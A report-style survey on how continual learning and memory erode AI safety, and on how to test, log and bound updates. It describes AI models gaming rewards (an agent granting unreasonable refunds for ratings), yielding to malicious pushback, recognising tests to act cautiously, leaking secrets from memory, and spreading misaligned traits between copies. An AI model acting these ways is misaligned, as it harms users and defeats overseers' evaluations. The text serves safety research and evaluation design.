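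*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could switch a model between misaligned and realigned several times. This suggests that realigning a model is possible but may not protect it from the next batch of bad examples.

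### Safety after repeated updates

Most of the experiments so far involved a single round of fine-tuning, but Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, using 5,000 examples for each. After each subject, they calculated a safety score out of 100 by averaging the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| After training on | Ordinary updates | 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
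|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Mixing in safety examples only slowed the decline. SafeAnchor, the paper's own method, uses 500 examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safety. It then removes most of each update's component along those directions, much as the orthogonal step for video streams removes the part of a gradient that overlaps with earlier gradients. SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's output on the safety examples. After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and adds more safety training if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent.

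These figures come from one preprint on small, old models, and the starting score looks too high. Even with perfect scores for refusals and bias, Llama-2-7B would need 74 out of 100 for truthfulness to average 91.4, which would be surprising for that model. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact numbers. The training data also differed from a stream because engineers had chosen it, and they had a clear point between subjects to run the safety test.

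Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute Zero, a method in which nobody chooses the data because the model learns by solving coding tasks it sets itself. They ran it on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps and tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety fell gradually, even though the self-made tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate test, a short round of safety training after the self-training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. The models were base and coding models, which presumably had less safety training to lose than a commercial assistant.

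The results of both studies are discouraging for small doses of safety retraining. The LessWrong essay proposes another version, in which a model that learns every day also gets a little character training before each daily release. Character training aims to shape the assistant's overall personality and values, and the essay expresses cautious optimism that it will get better at withstanding later fine-tuning. The essay does not test this proposal, and a test would need to run for months because the losses in the table were modest after one update and severe after five.

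### An assistant that learns to give in

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model could gradually refuse less often, even without bad data or an attacker. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. A user asks for code that exploits a security flaw, and the assistant refuses. The user replies that she is a security professional and needs it for a test her client has authorised. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so complying usually ends well. If the updates reward user satisfaction, the assistant will learn to comply more often.

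Some invented numbers show how this might happen. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who push back have a legitimate reason. The assistant earns 1 if it complies, because the user is pleased, and −1 if it refuses again. The five malicious users are just as pleased as the others, so complying earns an average of 1 and is always the better choice. Now suppose the reward also included the damage, so that helping a malicious user scored −100 in total. Complying would then earn

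0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05

and refusing would be better. But the damage happens outside the conversation, where a measure of satisfaction cannot record it.

Let p be the probability that the assistant complies after pushback, and let θ be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The reinforcement-learning formula from Cursor's case then gives this average change per update:

θ ← θ + η·p(1 − p)·(R_comply − R_refuse)

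The two rewards differ by 2. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and an update every five hours, an assistant that starts by complying 5 per cent of the time changes as follows:

| Updates | Days | Complies after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 21 | 25% |
| 150 | 31 | 76% |
| 200 | 42 | 91% |

After six weeks, a malicious user who pushes back succeeds 91 per cent of the time, even though malicious users have not become more common or more skilful. The speed of this change depends on the learning rate, which is arbitrary here. The change starts slowly whatever the learning rate, because the assistant at first complies so rarely that it seldom earns the reward for doing so. The assistant may also learn to grant immediately the kinds of request that it used to grant only after an argument, which would lower its overall refusal rate.

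No published experiment appears to have run this whole chain, but parts of it exist. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that updates an agent's weights while people use it, learning from their corrections and repeated questions. This kind of feedback can be biased against justified refusals, as Meta's predictor of heart emojis was. A separate safety reward, like the one Meta used, could help here too, but it would have to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones, which is difficult when both users type the same words.

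### Refusals and growing memory

The closest experiment to this chain changed the assistant's memory but not its weights. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave assistants harmless records of ten invented users' earlier chats about topics such as hobbies, work and plans. They then made the same harmful requests with and without these memories. They tested five language models, each with five memory systems, and the memory system supplied three memories with each request.

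The share of requests that GPT-4o answered harmfully rose from 14.5 per cent without memories to between 24.5 and 29.3 per cent with them. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 9.0 per cent to between 21.4 and 30.9 per cent. The average rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 16 to 244 per cent of its original value. In one example, an assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

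Further tests with GPT-4o supported this explanation. When the researchers added chats on a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. The true background made the request look reasonable, just as the security professional's explanation did. This can happen in the first conversation that draws on the memory, whereas the earlier example required many updates to the weights.

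Even memories of routine programming can weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through standard software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4 per cent with them. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

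None of this shows that the risk keeps growing as memory fills up. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. In the first test, an agent handled the email of an Enron employee in the period before the company collapsed. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Any test on real news could mislead in the same way, because the news also changes over time.

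They therefore saved the memory at regular intervals and, for each saved copy, gave the same 40 requests to an agent with access to it and an agent without. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory made it, the agent without memory did not, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, agents that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent, while an agent that used only recent records often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. The requests were chosen because they had caused trouble before, so these rates are weak evidence of how common violations are in ordinary use.

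The trend also appeared in agents that use a computer on a programmer's behalf, built on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When the researchers gave these agents up to 20,000 tokens of notes on routine, unrelated work, the agents became more likely to expose passwords and similar secrets. The increase was smallest for Opus and largest for Haiku, and no agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

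Stored preferences can cause less obvious errors. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user who was, for example, impatient or careful with money. The agents then chose worse settings for tasks where those preferences did not apply. This happened in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. The researchers had refined their scenarios to provoke this error, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

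None of these memories came from news or a camera. A home robot's notes could plausibly have the same effect, since a month of entries about a user's chemistry hobby might make a dangerous question look routine. Descriptions of public events seem less likely to do this because they contain little about the person asking.

### Three routes to different goals

An assistant that gives in too easily still has the goal of helping its users. The LessWrong sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", which includes the essay on safety and alignment, also discusses how an assistant's goals might change.

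Later learning can undo safety training most directly through generalization that the developer no longer controls. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior. After release, the tasks come from the model's job, and the essay compares this to what happens to people at work. Someone whose employer rewards billable hours may become less honest about their time, and a salesperson may become more manipulative. The essay also mentions a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

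This route has the most evidence. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that learned from stored ratings of its past actions. Its behavior was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Its safety collapsed by round 60. Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow lesson can affect behavior much more broadly than this. But these experiments measure behavior, and a habit of giving refunds is not yet a goal that the agent would pursue in new ways. The essay suggests, based on argument rather than experiment, that tasks lasting weeks would push models further towards planning for particular outcomes.

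The second route is reflection. An agent may come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, a process Richard Ngo calls value systematization. Utilitarians, for instance, start from common moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This process can lead to conclusions that many people welcome, such as concern for animals, and to monstrous ones, such as killing everyone to end suffering.

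An assistant might have several reasons to examine its values. Its instructions to be helpful and harmless sometimes conflict, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. It may face situations where nobody has said what people would want. Some developers ask for reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will come to endorse its values after careful thought. A change in beliefs about the world can also affect values. If a model cares about conscious beings and then concludes that consciousness does not exist, it has to decide what, if anything, to care about instead.

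One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without questioning the goal. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that it is less obvious whether the agent would also question its highest goals, and that several other researchers disagree with the essay's view. Continual learning matters here because a frozen model without memory loses any conclusions about its goals when the session ends, while a learning system can keep them. The essay doesn't cite an experiment in which this has happened. It also describes some systematization as desirable, because moral progress among people has involved it too.

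In the third route, personas or values spread between copies of a model through a shared memory or shared updates. So far, personas have spread mostly with people's help. Adele Lopez has documented "spiral personas" that persuaded users to call them up in new chats and to post prompts online that would recreate them. Alex Mallen argues that a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, so its values would spread more readily than harmless ones. The argument applies only if some copy acquires such values in the first place.

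There is better evidence that traits can pass between models through training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a version of GPT-4.1 that showed emergent misalignment to generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as models trained on numbers from aligned models. Fine-tuning on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems had nearly the same effect, producing misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

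They also prove that such transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simple case shows why. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output on any input then changes by about JΔ, where J is a table of slopes that shows how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one step of size η towards the teacher's new output, using a squared-error loss, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

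Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases not at all, whatever the input is about.

In the experiments, traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. Copies of one assistant meet this condition, so if each learned from the others' output, a bad trait might spread even if a filter checked every word. Models that were only given the same data in their input, without training on it, never picked up the trait. A shared text memory therefore seems safe from this kind of transfer, though not from instructions written in plain words. Because of the same effect, replaying text from a frozen, well-behaved copy during training may help preserve that copy's values as well as its skills, but this needs testing on models that have already drifted apart.

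The three routes could also combine. One copy might learn a bad habit on a job, turn it into a general goal through reflection, and then pass it on to other copies. Each step would need its own evidence, and only the first and last have any.

### Readable memories and faster repairs

All three routes are easier to block if updates are small and people can read them. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) found that ordinary conversations substantially changed the stored state of agents built on four different models. Its remedy, StateGuard, compares the state files before and after each task and reverses dangerous edits before they become permanent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead check what the agent retrieves before it answers. Their monitor caught 97 to 98 per cent of violations in the two simulated offices, but its overall scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms.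 Neither method would work on changed weights, because weights contain no text to check.

When a system must change its weights, the keynote suggests borrowing an idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. New experience readily changes beliefs at the edge, while those at the center, such as logic and basic values, are much harder to change. Methods designed to prevent forgetting might similarly hold a model's central values in place. SafeAnchor is an early attempt at something similar, but it protects tested behaviors such as refusing, which may not amount to values. A developer would also need to be sure the values were right before making them hard to change.

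Competition could weaken these safeguards. The essay expresses hope that companies will not offer the public agents whose weights can change without limit, but it predicts that open-source versions will appear once the technique is common. If those versions are much more capable, companies may feel pressure to offer such agents too.

Continual learning could also make some safety work easier. When a deployed assistant behaves badly in a new kind of situation, its developer could train it on that case straight away. Today the quick fix is usually a change to the system prompt, as with GPT-4o's flattery, and retraining might be more robust. But according to the essay, a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well. The experiments on safety retraining give some reason for that doubt, because a model that had lost part of its safety through self-training regained little of it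 afterwards.

Memories that people can read would give overseers something to examine besides a model's answers and written reasoning. They would show what the system has learned about its job and its users, and one commenter on the essay thinks that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it says. Some systems delete their reasoning after each answer, so an assistant asked to justify a past action may no longer have the reasoning behind it. A good record of its actions would help it explain them, but only if it reports that record honestly.

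## Testing a model that keeps changing

Readable notes can show an overseer what an assistant has stored, but someone still has to test how it behaves. Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in a model card, a document that describes what the model can do and where it fails. These results stay valid until the developer replaces the model if its weights are frozen and it has no memory, but if the model keeps learning, the results describe only the version the developer tested.

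### When a test result expires

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described how continual learning can make a government institute's model evaluations out of date. The institute tests a model and writes a report, but if the model keeps learning from its users, the report soon describes a version that nobody uses any more. In the initiative's example, a coding assistant has little ability to exploit security flaws when evaluators test it. Over the next six months it learns from security researchers who discuss such flaws for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them without anyone intending this. The initiative says such an evaluation has a half-life but doesn't estimate how long it is.

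Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that current tests cost too much to repeat continually. She suggests that how serious the problem is may depend on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company updates its own model every minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day. *Position* (2026) argues for letting deployed systems keep learning, but it also calls for validation throughout deployment as well as before it.

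Part of a test result survives if the update is small. A developer can measure the KL divergence between the tested model's answers and the current model's on a set of prompts. A standard theorem, Pinsker's inequality, then limits how far the rate of any behavior on those prompts can have changed:

change ≤ √(D_KL/2)

D_KL is computed over whole answers and averaged over the prompts. It must stay below 0.0002 to guarantee that harmful answers have become at most one percentage point more common, which is about a millionth per token in a 200-token answer. Few useful updates are likely to be that small, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside the set.

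Test results stay valid for longer when a system stores what it learns as readable text, because the weights that were tested don't change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough for such systems, if the notes can change the system only to a limited extent. In the experiments on memory, however, a few harmless records were enough to weaken an assistant's refusals, which suggests more caution. A test with an empty memory shows how the system behaves on a user's first day, so the developer should also test it with a full memory.

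### Measuring what an update adds and removes

A developer can track how a model changes by testing it on old and new tasks after every update. This table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a model that learns news from spring, then summer, then autumn.

| Time of test | Spring news | Summer news | Autumn news |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| After the spring update | 80 | 57 | 52 |
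| After the summer update | 74 | 78 | 54 |
| After the autumn update | 70 | 75 | 81 |

Each update taught the model the new season's news but cost it some accuracy on earlier seasons. Backward transfer (BWT) summarises that cost:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i)

T is the number of updates. R_i,i is the accuracy on task i just after the model learned it, and R_T,i is the accuracy on the same task after the last update. The sum covers every task except the last. In the example,

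BWT = ½ · [(70 − 80) + (75 − 78)] = −6.5

so the model lost an average of 6.5 percentage points on the earlier tasks. A positive value would mean that later updates had improved its performance on them.

BWT does not use the first row of the table. If the spring update had lowered accuracy on spring news from 60 to 50 per cent and accuracy had then stayed at 50, spring would have contributed zero to BWT despite the 10-point drop.

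*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that a measure of forgetting can miss a drop in performance in software that plans a car's path. The researchers took two trained planners, treated them as already deployed, and updated them on seven groups of real driving recordings, each covering a situation such as following another car or waiting for pedestrians. They scored each version in a simulator from 0 to 1. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in a group's score between the end of training on that group and the end of all training. In 12 runs with one planner, BWT was −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the planner's score just after training on each group already averaged 0.130 below the original planner's, and its final score was 0.135 below.

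BWT can also be near zero when many individual results change, as in the news updates. Across the same 12 runs, the planner went from pass to fail 116 times on scenarios from earlier groups, and from fail to pass 117 times. Some of these changes were noise, because two planners that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore recommend counting the scenarios that the deployed version passed and the new one fails, and comparing that count with the difference between seeds.

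Quick tests can also give misleading results. Li and colleagues compared the planned paths with what human drivers had done in the recordings, which is much faster than simulation. On this test, 6 of the 12 final planners beat the original. In the simulator, where the planner's choices determined what happened next, all 12 scored lower than the original. The quick test did detect the runs in which the other planner collapsed altogether, so it is a reasonable way to catch severe failures but a poor basis for approving a release. Multiple-choice tests may well have the same weakness for an assistant that has to complete long tasks in use.

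The timing of tests matters too. One group of recordings, labelled "stationary", badly damaged the second planner whenever it trained on them without protection, but the next update largely repaired the damage. Someone who tested only the final version would have missed this unless that group came last, but drivers would have had the damaged version until the next update. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) had already described such temporary forgetting in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. They call it the stability gap, and researchers miss it if they test only at the end of each task.

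The easiest measure to collect is accuracy on the next few items in the stream, since they arrive anyway. But *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed that image classifiers could score very well on this measure without looking at the images, by exploiting patterns in the order of the labels. For example, when several pictures of dogs arrive in a row, repeating the last answer is usually right.

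### Does experience help agents with memory?

A capable model can also do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system in two ways, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once with a fresh start on every task. They define gain as

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh)/(r_max − r_fresh)

where r_exp and r_fresh are the average rewards with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible reward. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.25. Experience has given it a quarter of the improvement that was available.

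The benchmark covers software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more if it uses fewer, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent has to discard part of what it has learned.

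| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain, % | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Its history, shortened when it gets long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Extracted facts, of which it retrieves ten (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Its full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| A notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
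| A list of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
| A notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |

Keeping the full history worked better than Sonnet's notepad and two of GPT-5.4's memory systems, but Mem0 did as well as the full history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad than without one. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems is therefore too broad. The finding that all the systems missed most of the possible improvement is better supported. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when the feedback contradicted them.

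The study also measured the gain just after a change in the environment, when only old lessons can help, separately from the gain later on. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain just after a change, so it was mostly relearning each new situation. No system's weights changed during the study, and the longest series had 90 tasks, so the results don't show how an assistant would change over months.

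The choice of tasks strongly affects such results. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares streams of coding, research and language tasks arranged so that solutions to earlier tasks are useful later with ordinary streams that were not arranged this way. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they helped agents learn on the arranged streams, but hardly at all on the ordinary ones. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A developer who tests only on arranged streams will therefore overestimate what users gain.

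In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory set-up beat having no memory for all ten models tested, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that lessons from one kind of code repair can interfere with another. With a separate memory for each kind of task, its agent scored 0.063 higher than with a shared memory, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. This implies that the shared memory was slightly worse than no updates at all.

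These benchmarks measure usefulness, not safety, but the same subtraction also works for safety. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used it to isolate the violations that came from an agent's memory.

### Testing where a system could end up

A benchmark usually follows a few fixed sequences of tasks, whereas copies of a deployed assistant meet different users and may come to behave differently. Since nobody could fully test every copy after every update, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying trajectories, the paths that a system's behavior takes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would repeatedly put the system through long periods of simulated use. They would script some inputs, including attacks, have simulated users react to what the system does, and let the system choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals they would pause learning, test the system's abilities and tendencies,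 and then resume learning.

These tests would show which kinds of behavior the system can develop and how likely each one is. Evaluators could also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. The tests would have to be broad, because learning can have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose developers rewarded a "nerdy" personality, which made it talk about goblins more often.

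No one has fully tested the proposal yet. The closest example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence builds up within one session. Forecasting the effects of months of learning is much harder, and they discuss two reasons it might fail.

Tiny differences between two copies of a model may grow as the copies update. If the difference increases by 10 per cent with each update, it will be about 900,000 times as large after 144 updates, so a difference too small to measure at the start could determine how the copies behave a month later. If it shrinks by 10 per cent each time, it will practically disappear. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules that make such differences shrink, but nobody yet knows whether differences grow or shrink in learning assistants.

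The system may also have several stable patterns of behavior, and the simulations may never reach the bad one. A 50-round simulation would have shown no problem with the customer-service agent that later learned to give unreasonable refunds. Running more simulations reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If 100 simulated runs all go well, and the simulations match real use perfectly, the share of deployed copies that go wrong could still be as high as 3 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. With a million users, that would be 30,000 people.

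### How many prompts and how many false alarms

Testing every version also creates a statistical problem. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce 144 versions in 30 days. Suppose a developer tests each one for harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, and raises an alarm if this is higher than in the released version at the 5 per cent significance level. If the model never gets any worse, the developer can still expect

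144 × 0.05 = 7.2

false alarms.

Each test also needs enough prompts to detect a real change. If p₀ is the released version's rate of harmful compliance and p₁ is the higher rate that the developer wants to detect, the number of prompts for each version is about

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z_α is 1.645. For 80 per cent power, which means detecting a real rise four times out of five, z_β is 0.842. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, the developer needs

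n = 2.487² × (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.01² ≈ 1,800

prompts per version. Detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent would take about 6,100.

Small tests can miss real losses. With 56 scenarios, Li and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.14 on their scale from 0 to 1, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Two methods of updating the second planner appeared harmless on that test, but on 630 scenarios they scored 0.820 and 0.829, below the original planner's 0.851. Quick tests in other studies have the same weakness. *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026) trained a model on four groups of examples in turn and also ran a quick test with 32 examples per group after each stage. A score near 50 per cent on such a test has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

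The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for repeated tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 144 tests, the level falls from 5 per cent to 0.035 per cent, z_α rises to 3.39, and each version needs about 5,300 prompts. The chance of any false alarm in 30 days is then at most 5 per cent.

A cheaper method is to repeat the test after each alarm, giving 1,800 new prompts to both the new version and the released one. The developer acts only if the second test also finds a rise. If the two results are independent, the three policies compare as follows:

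| Policy | Prompts in 30 days | Expected false alarms | Chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in a given version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 260,000 | 7.2 | 80% |
| Bonferroni correction | 760,000 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Second test after each alarm | 290,000 | 0.36 | 64% |

Testing the next version partly makes up for the lower chance of detection in the last row. If the rise persists, the chance of confirming it in at least one of the two versions is 87 per cent.

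A large company can easily run this many prompts. Chan's objection about cost applies more to tests that need human experts or long tasks. It also applies if every user has a separate model, because testing a million models once would take 1.8 billion prompts.

A strict test can also block useful updates. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a developer who rejects every update will have a perfect safety record, but the system will never learn. It recommends checking how many useful updates the tests reject, as well as how many harmful ones they let through.

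### Leaks, recognition and slow change

A model that keeps learning may also learn from the tests. If testers use the same interface as ordinary users, their questions and reactions can enter the next update, and the model may learn to pass the test without becoming any safer. The developer can prevent this fairly easily by testing a separate copy with learning switched off and deleting it afterwards. It is harder to stop the questions from reaching the model in other ways, such as when someone posts them online and a web crawler collects them.

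Tests can lose their value even if no questions leak. Suppose 144 versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 70 per cent and take the same 500-question test. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 75 per cent by luck, and a developer who selects it will think the model has improved. *When Validation Stops Learning* therefore uses new tests after the developer has chosen a candidate, and keeps the results of its wider audit out of the learning process.

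The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model may also learn to recognise tests, perhaps from their formal wording or systematic probing, and behave more cautiously during them. Cursor's Composer can already sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment. A developer can check for test-specific caution by comparing how often the model refuses requests in tests with how often it refuses similar requests from real users. A large gap would be a warning sign, though the requests might differ in ways the developer has overlooked.

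A model could also recognize a test if its memory seemed unrealistic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a laboratory could write a memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce months of causally connected events. The alternative is to test copies of deployed systems with their real memories, but that costs more, and the developer would need permission from the users whose private lives those memories record.

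Some checks can run during ordinary use, when the model has its real memory and there is no test for it to recognise. A February 2026 version of Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, with a fraction of the compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers can eventually check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. If 50 known features produced the refusals, a program could check them after every update and might detect damage before the model's answers changed.

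Researchers build a probe or a map of features for one version of a model's weights, and later learning may change what its internal activity means. The developer would need to recheck the probe on known examples after each update. Filters that check only the finished answer, such as those for toxic language, don't have this problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to miss new kinds of harmful behavior.

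A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can easily miss slow changes. In the invented example of an assistant that learns to give in when users push back, compliance rose from 5 to 91 per cent in six weeks, but no single update raised it by more than about 1.25 percentage points. Detecting that largest step would take about 20,000 prompts per version. By the hundredth update, compliance had reached 25 per cent, and about 40 prompts would be enough to detect the difference from the released version. The developer therefore needs to compare each new version with a fixed earlier one.

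### A possible schedule

*Physical AI* (2026) calls for version control and regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether anything has got worse, whenever learning changes a model's weights. It doesn't specify how often. For a model that updates every five hours, the results above suggest something like this:

| When | What to test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | 1,800 harmful requests and several hundred questions about skills and facts that shouldn't change | The last version that passed a full safety evaluation |
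| Every week | Hidden questions about that week's events, and pairs of questions that should get the same answer | The same questions put to the released version |
| Every month, or after a trigger | A full safety evaluation with human experts, long tasks and realistic memories | The last version that passed, and the original release |

The short test is mainly meant to flag possible problems. The developer runs it on a copy of the model with learning switched off. If the result is bad, the developer repeats the test with new prompts before acting, which may mean stopping or reversing the update. The questions should stay the same long enough to compare versions. When the developer has to replace some of them, the reference version should answer the new ones too.

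A full evaluation should run before the month is up if an alarm is confirmed, a new source of data is added, the reward changes, or the gap between the model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use grows. The full evaluation includes the original release because comparing only with the previous month could miss slow changes. The monthly schedule is a compromise, since any fault that the short test doesn't cover could reach users for up to 30 days. A system that can cause serious harm therefore needs more frequent full evaluations or fewer updates between them.

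For the weekly test, people or a program can write questions from new articles, as Daily Oracle does every day, and keep the questions out of the training data. Some questions should cover articles the model has trained on, and others should cover articles it hasn't, because the web-training experiments showed improvement on both. Other questions can be about events that haven't happened yet. Nobody can leak the answers before the events, but the developer has to wait for the results. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a benchmark called FutureSim tests forecasts of world events by revealing the news in date order.

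The pairs of questions come from Chan's keynote, which borrows a method called metamorphic testing. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them equally by day and by night in both years. Similarly, an assistant that has learned about a new tax should give the same rate to a user who supports the government and to one who opposes it. The tester doesn't need to know the correct rate to notice a difference, which helps when the facts keep changing. But a model that gives everyone the same wrong rate will pass. Chan also notes that nobody had yet applied the method to continual learning.

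## Limiting, logging and reversing updates

On the schedule above, a model that updates every five hours can go through 144 updates between full evaluations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if they can carry a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer evaluated, and argues that unbounded updates make all the risks it discusses much more severe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has suggested safeguards for the time between tests, including drift limits that trigger a new evaluation when exceeded, logs of what a model has learned in use, and a separation between stable and trainable parts. It says that none of them is fully developed. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers updated only a few times.

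### Measuring how far a model has moved

The cheapest measure of drift is the distance between the tested weights, θ₀, and the weights after t updates:

‖θ_t − θ₀‖

A limit on how far the weights move needs no test questions, but distance is a poor guide to behavior. Suppose a model computes ŷ = w₁w₂x, with weights 2 and 0.5. Changing them to 4 and 0.25 moves them a distance of about 2 and leaves every output the same. Lowering only the second weight to 0.4 moves them a distance of 0.1 and cuts every output by a fifth. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes earlier work by Peng and colleagues on "safety basins", regions of weights within which a model stays safe and beyond which safety collapses sharply. A limit on distance would work well inside a basin, but a developer doesn't know in advance where the edge is.

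KL divergence compares the outputs instead. For one question, it is

D_KL(p₀ ‖ p_t) = Σ p₀(a) log(p₀(a)/p_t(a))

where p₀(a) and p_t(a) are the probabilities that the tested model and the current model give answer a, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a harmful request has two possible answers, refusing and complying. The tested model refuses 95 per cent of the time and the current one 90 per cent. With natural logarithms,

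0.95 · log(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.10) = 0.0514 − 0.0347 ≈ 0.017

KL divergence measures how much two models' output distributions differ, and is zero if the models behave identically. In the experiments of *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model had forgotten, for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it reached a similar score on the new task with a smaller divergence.

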